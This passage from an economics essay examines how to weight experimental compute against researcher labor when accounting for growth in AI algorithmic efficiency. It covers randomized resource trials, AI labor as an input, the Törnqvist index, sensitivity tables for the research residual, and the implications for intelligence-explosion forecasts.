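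*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes later interviews in which 11 researchers mentioned compute as a limiting factor and 5 mentioned data. We can't get weights from these counts, because a researcher can call an input a limit without saying how much having more of it would help.

Forecasters have had to choose numbers anyway. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's members say that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. One parameter is how many times faster research would go with unlimited coding labor and the same chips, and its 90 percent interval runs from 2 to about 200. With the model's median settings for substitution and diminishing returns, that interval implies a weight on compute between about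 0.5 and 0.92.

Kwa (2026) uses the same weights as Tadepalli, 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on compute, which he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

### Randomizing researchers and chips

A trial could replace these guesses with measurements. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give teams random amounts of research labor and experimental compute. In the simplest version, one group of teams gets the usual resources, a second gets more researchers, a third gets more chips and a fourth gets more of both. If every team works on the same problem, such as cutting the compute needed to train a model to a fixed score, analysts can calculate the weights from the groups' average results in the same way as from the managers' answers. Random assignment avoids the endogeneity that biases regressions.

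The trial would need many teams or large differences in resources between groups. Suppose the true effects are those in the example above, and teams' results vary by about 30 percent for unrelated reasons. With doubled inputs, about 15 teams per group are enough for the effect of extra researchers to be twice its standard error. But distinguishing a σ of 0.7 from a σ of 1 means detecting a difference of only 0.04 log points, which takes about 1,000 teams per group. With tenfold increases, the difference is about 0.40 log points, and nine teams per group would be enough.

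Few labs would give some teams ten times as many researchers as others just to take a measurement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version of the experiment that uses AI agents in place of people. A lab could run the same agents on the same problem hundreds of times with different budgets. This would measure how well chips can replace AI labor, but only on problems that agents can handle, and the result may differ for human labor.

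Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random compute budgets and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They warn that testing at frontier scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organizations have. But tests at the largest scale matter most if experiments have to grow with frontier runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also leaves open whether they do. A trial among separate teams would also miss some effects on the lab as a whole, because teams copy one another's discoveries.

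The closest experiment randomized access to AI but did not vary researchers or chips. In early 2025, METR had 16 open-source developers do some tasks with AI tools and others without (METR 2026). According to Kwa, the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR could not measure the effect of later tools in the same way because developers had become too reluctant to work without AI for a randomized trial.

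### AI systems as research labor

AI research labor is harder to weight than human labor, because it can grow in quantity and improve in quality at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues measure it as

N = K·C^γ

K is inference compute, which runs the AI workers, and C is the capability of each worker. One percent more capability has the same effect as γ percent more workers. If the lab minimizes its costs, one percent more AI labor raises research effort by S_K percent, where S_K is AI labor's cost share. The elasticity of research effort with respect to capability is therefore γ·S_K.

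They put γ at 0.15 to 0.3 when capability is the exponential of ECI, so one more ECI point is worth 16 to 35 percent more AI workers. The estimate combines two studies of different tasks and is out of date. They found no data on S_K, but Anthropic's July figure of 12 percent of R&D compute gives an idea of its size. If compute makes up three-quarters of the research budget, S_K is 0.09, and one more ECI point raises research effort by 1.4 to 2.7 percent.

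Self-reported productivity gives a much higher number. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues spread this over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9 percent per point. They say fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but even 9 percent is below the 15 percent at which, in their model, AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips. With γ at 0.3 or less, AI labor would have to take up at least half of research spending to reach 15 percent.

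Much of the gap between 9 percent and 1.4 to 2.7 percent disappears if the fourfold speed-up applies only to the work of human researchers. With a labor weight between 0.25 (the share in MiniMax's accounts) and 0.55 (Greenblatt's figure), the survey implies 2.2 to 4.8 percent per ECI point. The comparison is rough because, for most of that period, labs spent far less on AI labor than Anthropic did in July.

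### What a reported speed-up measures

METR's survey of 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026, shows how much the answer depends on the question. Respondents gave a median of 3x for how much faster AI made them at their tasks, but medians of 1.4x to 2x on three questions about how much more valuable their work had become. One of those three asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them.

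Speedup and value can diverge because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. Someone might spend a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI didn't affect the rest of the work, the whole week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without it, even if the website was nearly worthless. Value is closer to what growth accounting needs, but METR still doubts the survey answers. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers instead.

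Kwa avoids self-reports by starting from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes researchers used to spend half their time coding and uses that share as code's weight, as an analyst would use a budget share. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function with no gain in other work, a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

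Kwa's result barely depends on how well code can replace other work. If the two are complements, with a σ of 0.5, researchers must have become about 23 times faster at coding to produce eight times as much code, and they used the time saved for other work. Their output then rises by a factor of 2.75. If σ is 3, they code only about four times faster but spend nearly all their time on it, and their output rises by a factor of 3.07. Kwa's estimate would be lower if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. Assuming AI code is 1.83 times as long and less helpful for important work, he gets a factor of about 2.

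The weight on labor determines how much a researcher speed-up raises the lab's overall pace of research. A speed-up of 2.83 raises it 1.77-fold at Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 and 1.30-fold at a weight of 0.25. Anthropic said in April that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling. If researchers had become four times as productive, the weight on labor would have to be below ln 2/ln 4, or 0.5. If they had become 2.83 times as productive, it could be as high as 0.67.

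### An input that starts near zero

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used for internal coding. That share must have started below 1 percent, because it can't exceed 100 percent. An accountant who kept the starting share as the weight would therefore credit this 100-fold growth, or 4.61 log points, with adding less than 0.05 log points to research effort.

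Suppose AI labor starts at 0.1 percent of research spending and grows 100-fold while its unit cost and all other inputs stay the same. Its share of spending rises to 9.1 percent. If the shares equal the elasticities throughout, the true contribution is 0.094 log points.

| Weight on AI labor | Contribution, log points |
|---|---|
| Starting share | 0.005 |
| Average of the first and last shares | 0.21 |
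| Last share | 0.42 |
| Average share in each month, added up | 0.098 |

Weighting by the starting share misses 95 percent of AI labor's contribution, which ends up in the residual as a rise in research productivity. Averaging the first and last shares, as official statisticians do, gives more than twice the right contribution, because most of the 100-fold growth happened while the share was still tiny. Monthly shares come close to the right answer, but labs don't publish them. If the lab had used no AI labor at the start, AI labor's growth rate would be infinite and its weight zero, and no fixed-weight calculation would work.

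The quantity of AI labor is uncertain too. OpenAI also reports that its internal use of agent tokens grew about 22-fold, or 3.1 log points, and cautions that usage doesn't measure research progress. If both figures cover the same work, compute per token rose several-fold, perhaps because the models were larger. Measuring AI labor by compute and then adjusting for better models could count part of the improvement twice.

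AI labor also takes chips away from experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that, because experiments are the bottleneck, a lab should run no AI researchers until their ideas are better than the best human's. Labs evidently see other uses for AI researchers, such as debugging and writing code. But if a lab has divided its chips well, moving one more chip from experiments to AI labor leaves research effort about the same. Anyone who counts the 100-fold growth in AI labor therefore also has to subtract the experiments those chips would have run.

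## The same input growth under different weights

Analysts have given compute a weight anywhere from zero to one in the research stage. To see how much the choice matters, suppose that in one year a lab's experimental compute grows fourfold, its research staff doubles and its algorithmic efficiency triples. These are illustrative round numbers, close to recent estimates. In log points, they are 1.39, 0.69 and 1.10.

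With constant returns and a weight of w on compute, researchers get a weight of 1 − w, and research effort grows by

g(R) = w·g(E) + (1 − w)·g(L)

The residual in the table is g(A) − g(R), the growth in efficiency that growth in research effort doesn't account for. This calculation treats the level of algorithmic efficiency, not its growth rate, as the output of research. The last column repeats the calculation for a year in which efficiency grows tenfold.

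| Compute's weight | Where the weight comes from | Growth of research effort | Residual, efficiency up 3-fold | Residual, efficiency up 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff growth used alone | 0.69 | +0.41 | +1.61 |
| 0.20 | Payrolls in research services | 0.83 | +0.27 | +1.47 |
| 0.34 | Regression on computer-vision papers | 0.93 | +0.17 | +1.37 |
| 0.45 | Greenblatt's judgement | 1.01 | +0.09 | +1.30 |
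| 0.59 | Anthropic's 2025 budget (lower limit) | 1.10 | 0.00 | +1.20 |
| 0.75 | MiniMax's 2025 budget | 1.21 | −0.11 | +1.09 |
| 0.87 | OpenAI's 2024 budget, without stock pay | 1.30 | −0.20 | +1.01 |
| 1 | Compute growth used alone | 1.39 | −0.29 | +0.92 |

If efficiency tripled, the weight determines whether it grew faster or slower than research effort, but a tenfold increase exceeds the growth in effort under every weight.

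Forecasters care about the sign because it shows whether g(A)/g(R), which Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research, is above one. In simple models where AI systems do all the research, a return above one means progress keeps accelerating. With threefold efficiency growth, the return falls from 1.58 at the top of the table to 0.79 at the bottom.

### Current growth rates

Labs don't publish the growth of their experimental compute, so analysts use the growth of their total compute or compute spending instead. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centers, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. After adjusting for better chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year, and it expects similar growth in 2026.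 The total includes the chips that serve customers.

Compute spending is growing at similar rates, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But growth accounting requires quantities, and spending also reflects prices, which have moved in both directions. *Measuring the AI Economy* estimates that US spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025 while raw capacity grew by more than 200 percent, so spending understated the growth in capacity by roughly 0.2 log points a year. In 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent, according to Epoch AI, so part of that year's increase in spending bought no extra computing.

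Measured input growth also depends on the unit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. A lab that uses its chips mostly for small training runs may therefore have gained much less than one that uses them for coding agents.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses staff growth at OpenAI of 0.85 log points a year since November 2022, or 2.3-fold a year. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a forum post that uses Epoch AI's data, gives 1.7-fold for OpenAI and threefold for Anthropic. It also warns that market-research firms often report higher headcounts than the press does, for unknown reasons.

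All of these figures count every employee. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees while stepping up its sales to businesses. Many of the new hires may therefore not be researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also cites growth of only 23 percent a year in research and engineering staff across the sector.

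Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary far more than estimates of the inputs. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. With updated data, the estimate's 95 percent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

The tenfold figure is Epoch AI's best guess for all of training, including the later stages and better data, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. Ho, who also wrote that analysis, says the guess might change for trivial reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate, using only models that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model.

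Mertens and colleagues' estimate is at the low end, at 7.5-fold over their whole study period, or between two- and threefold a year. But it includes only progress that developers share. Mertens and colleagues also found that developers' own techniques can change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61, so one lab's efficiency may grow much faster or slower than the shared rate.

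High estimates often depend on very few models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and it performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that repeating this fivefold reduction every month for a year would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

It is also unclear how much of the measured gain came from research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, accounts for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes 2,700-fold of that to changes that help more at larger scale, which leaves a factor of 2.6, or 0.09 log points a year. If we use 0.09 as the output of research, the residual is negative under every weight, between −0.60 and −1.30. This understates the contribution of research, since researchers had to invent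 the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, before anyone could scale it up. But counting the full gain gives researchers credit for growth in training compute.

### How far a change in weight moves the residual

Rearranging the formula for research effort gives

residual = g(A) − g(L) − w·[g(E) − g(L)]

If the weight on compute rises by Δw, the residual therefore changes by

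−Δw·[g(E) − g(L)]

Moving weight from researchers to compute lowers the residual by exactly the weight moved times the gap between the two growth rates, however large the change. In the example, the gap is 0.69 log points, so every 0.10 of weight moved lowers the residual by 0.07. Raising compute's weight from 0.20 to 0.75 lowers it by 0.38. If the number of researchers grew by only 23 percent a year, the gap would be 1.18 and the same change in weight would lower the residual by 0.65.

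Setting the residual to zero gives the weight at which its sign changes:

w = [g(A) − g(L)] / [g(E) − g(L)]

This is 0.58 if efficiency triples and 2.32 if it grows tenfold. A weight can't exceed one here, so the last column of the table has no negative numbers. The sign depends on the weight only when efficiency grows faster than one input and slower than the other. In this example, that means between twofold and fourfold a year, a range that includes the most widely used estimate, threefold.

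If both inputs grow equally fast, their weights don't affect the growth of research effort. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, researchers and experimental compute both triple each year, so research effort triples too. Efficiency also triples, which makes the residual zero and the return to research exactly one. The two inputs grow at the same rate partly because of the data available. The compute figure is based on the growth of all AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff figure on total headcount at the labs. The weights still matter for a lab whose experimental compute grows fourfold while its research team doubles.

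The same rule works for more than two inputs. Suppose AI research labor grows 100-fold in six months, or 4.61 log points, while researchers and experimental compute each grow by half their annual rate, or 0.55. Moving 0.01 of weight from either of those inputs to AI labor then lowers the residual by 0.04 log points.

The gap is smaller with Ho and Whitfill's figures than in the example. They use 1.3 log points for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for efficiency, and guess that compute makes up between 0.59 and 0.75 of research spending. The residual is −0.05 at their central compute weight of 0.67, +0.16 at 0.20 and −0.09 at 0.75. Their compute figure is the growth of OpenAI's spending, which probably understates the growth of its computing power in those years, so the true gap may be wider.

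*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* measures research input by staff alone in its baseline, because experimental compute isn't part of its model. With input growth of 0.86 and efficiency growth of 0.92, the return to research is 1.07. Giving compute a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill do, raises input growth to 1.15 and lowers the return to 0.80. The paper uses 1.15 as the upper end of its range for input growth.

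The weight matters more for forecasts than for the residual. Under Cobb-Douglas, if AI systems supply more and more research labor while the stock of chips stays fixed, only labor's part of research effort grows. Ho and Whitfill therefore multiply the return by 1 − w, where w is compute's weight. With their growth rates, raising w from 0.20 to 0.75 lowers the ordinary return from 1.17 to 0.93 and the return with fixed compute from 0.94 to 0.23.

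### Research productivity

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. For AI this is

P = g(A)/R

which is the research-stage equation with λ equal to one. P grows at the growth rate of g(A) minus the growth rate of R. If efficiency improves at a steady rate, g(A) doesn't change and P falls exactly as fast as effort rises.

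Since both compute and staff are growing, steady progress implies that research productivity is falling, whatever the weight on compute. In the example, productivity falls by 56 percent a year with a compute weight of 0.20, 67 percent with 0.59, 70 percent with 0.75 and 75 percent with 1. Over five years, it falls 64-fold at the lowest weight and 1,024-fold at the highest.

These figures are the same whether efficiency triples or grows tenfold every year. With tenfold growth and a weight of 0.75, the residual in the table is large and positive, at 1.09, yet research productivity falls by 70 percent. Efficiency rose more than effort did, but the lab needed more than three times as much effort as a year earlier to keep improving at the same rate.

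Even a dramatic acceleration in efficiency growth might not raise productivity. Suppose efficiency grew threefold last year and tenfold this year. The growth rate would have risen from 1.10 to 2.30 log points, an increase of 0.74 in its logarithm. The logarithm of research effort grew by more than that with any compute weight above 0.07.

Allowing for duplicated work makes the estimated fall in productivity slower. With λ at 0.75 instead of one and a compute weight of 0.75, productivity falls by 60 percent a year, because duplication explains part of the decline that had been attributed to ideas getting harder to find.

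Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have also needed ever more research to sustain steady growth. Bloom and colleagues usually measured research effort by dividing R&D spending by the wages of skilled workers. For an AI lab, this method would miss the falling price of chips. If chip prices fall by 0.30 log points a year and wages rise by 0.10, dividing by wages alone understates the annual growth of effort by 0.40·w, where w is compute's weight. With a weight of 0.75, the understatement is 0.30 log points.

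### Fixed weights and false changes in speed

A constant weight can also make productivity growth appear to change when it didn't, as may have happened with the Soviet Union. Suppose that in each of two years a lab's compute quadruples, its research staff doubles, and better research methods add 0.10 log points to efficiency. Compute starts with a weight of 0.75. If compute and researchers are complements (σ = 0.5), that weight falls to 0.60 after one year and 0.43 after two, so the inputs contribute less in the second year than in the first.

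If they are substitutes instead, with σ = 2 and a starting weight of 0.40, compute's weight rises to 0.49 and then to 0.57. The table compares calculations that use the starting weight with calculations that use the average of each year's first and last weights.

| Inputs | Year | Growth of efficiency | True residual | Starting weight kept | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 1 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
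| Complements | 2 | 1.15 | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Substitutes | 1 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Substitutes | 2 | 1.16 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

With the starting weight, the analyst finds a slowdown if the inputs are complements and an acceleration if they are substitutes. Another fixed weight would not correct this, because each input grows at the same rate in both years. Any constant weight therefore subtracts the same amount from each year's growth and leaves the false slowdown at 0.11 log points.

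The averaging method is called the Törnqvist index, after the statistician Leo Törnqvist. For inputs X_i with cost shares S_i, it calculates the growth of research effort between years t − 1 and t as

ln(R_t/R_(t−1)) = Σ_i ½·(S_i,t + S_i,t−1)·ln(X_i,t/X_i,t−1)

BLS weights each input by the average of its shares in adjacent years. An input's exact contribution is its growth at each moment times its weight at that moment, added up over the year. Averaging the first and last weights approximates this closely as long as the weight moves fairly steadily. The weight on AI research labor, which starts near zero, may not move steadily.

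The index also needs cost shares for at least two dates, and those shares must equal the true elasticities. Anthropic's accounts give only lower limits on compute's share, about 0.60 for the first half of 2025 and 0.43 for the first half of 2026, so the average share was at least 0.51. If Anthropic's inputs and efficiency had grown as in the example, its residual would have been at most about 0.05. The drop from 0.60 to 0.43 doesn't show that compute's true weight fell, because the second limit is much looser than the first.

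### From one residual to a range

Lab budgets mostly put compute's weight between 0.59 and 0.87. The forecasts of the five researchers Forethought interviewed are compatible with that range. They imply elasticities of 0.10 to 0.44 for labor, which would leave 0.56 to 0.90 for compute if λ were one and the elasticities were constant. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a 900-fold increase in labor. Evidence from outside the leading labs gives compute lower weights of 0.20 from payrolls and 0.34 from computer-vision papers.

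Some of this difference could be real. The vision papers date from 2012 to 2021, when researchers had far less compute, and compute's weight may have risen since. But if compute and researchers are complements, more compute per researcher should have lowered compute's weight, unless something else changed, such as the scale of useful experiments. The unsettled value of σ therefore matters a great deal when an analyst uses weights from another decade, though it matters little for one year's residual if that year's weights are available.

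A simple way to build a range is to change one number at a time. The next table starts from a compute weight of 0.67 and the growth rates in the example, which give a residual of −0.06.

| What changes | Low and high values | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Compute's weight | 0.20 to 1 | +0.27 to −0.29 |
| Growth of compute | 2.6-fold to 4.6-fold | +0.23 to −0.15 |
| Growth of research staff | 1.7-fold to 3-fold | −0.01 to −0.19 |
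| Growth of efficiency | 2-fold to 50-fold | −0.46 to +2.75 |

Uncertainty about efficiency moves the residual almost six times as far as uncertainty about the weight. If we let both vary, treating Epoch AI's 80 percent interval as a normal distribution in log points and every weight from 0.20 to 1 as equally likely, the 80 percent interval for the residual is −0.43 to 2.82. Fixing the weight at 0.60 barely narrows it, to −0.42 to 2.80. The weights would become the largest source of uncertainty only if researchers could measure efficiency growth much more precisely.

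*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does a fuller version of this for its own question, whether better software alone could make AI progress keep accelerating. It draws six uncertain quantities at random 200,000 times and reports a median and a 95 percent interval for each return. It then calculates that knowing the growth of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the answer, compared with 11 percent for the growth of research inputs and 2 percent for σ. The 11 percent includes the effect of compute's weight.

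The paper's range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02 log points a year, is probably too narrow. The paper combines four estimates, 0.09, 0.92, 0.99 and 1.17, and sets the width of the range by averaging the uncertainty within each source. Disagreement between the sources doesn't widen the range, so the lowest estimate, 0.09, falls outside it.

Reporting a separate range for each definition of efficiency would be clearer. In the example, weights of 0.59 to 0.75 give a residual between −0.11 and 0.00 if pretraining efficiency tripled, and between 1.09 and 1.20 if the efficiency of all training, including gains from better data, grew tenfold. A single range from −0.11 to 1.20 would suggest that the residual could be 0.6, which neither definition supports.

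Analysts should also avoid sampling linked numbers independently. They calculate algorithmic efficiency growth by subtracting the growth of training compute, and often assume that experimental compute grew at the same rate. If that rate is too high by 0.10 log points, estimated efficiency growth is too low by 0.10 and estimated effort growth is too high by 0.10·w, where w is the compute weight. With a weight of 0.75, the residual is too low by 0.175. The weight on training compute also affects the research residual. Raising the ECI slope from 6.5 to 8 cut efficiency growth by 0.43 log points in the earlier training example, and it would lower the research residual by the same amount, which is more than the effect of changing compute's research weight from 0.20 to 0.75.
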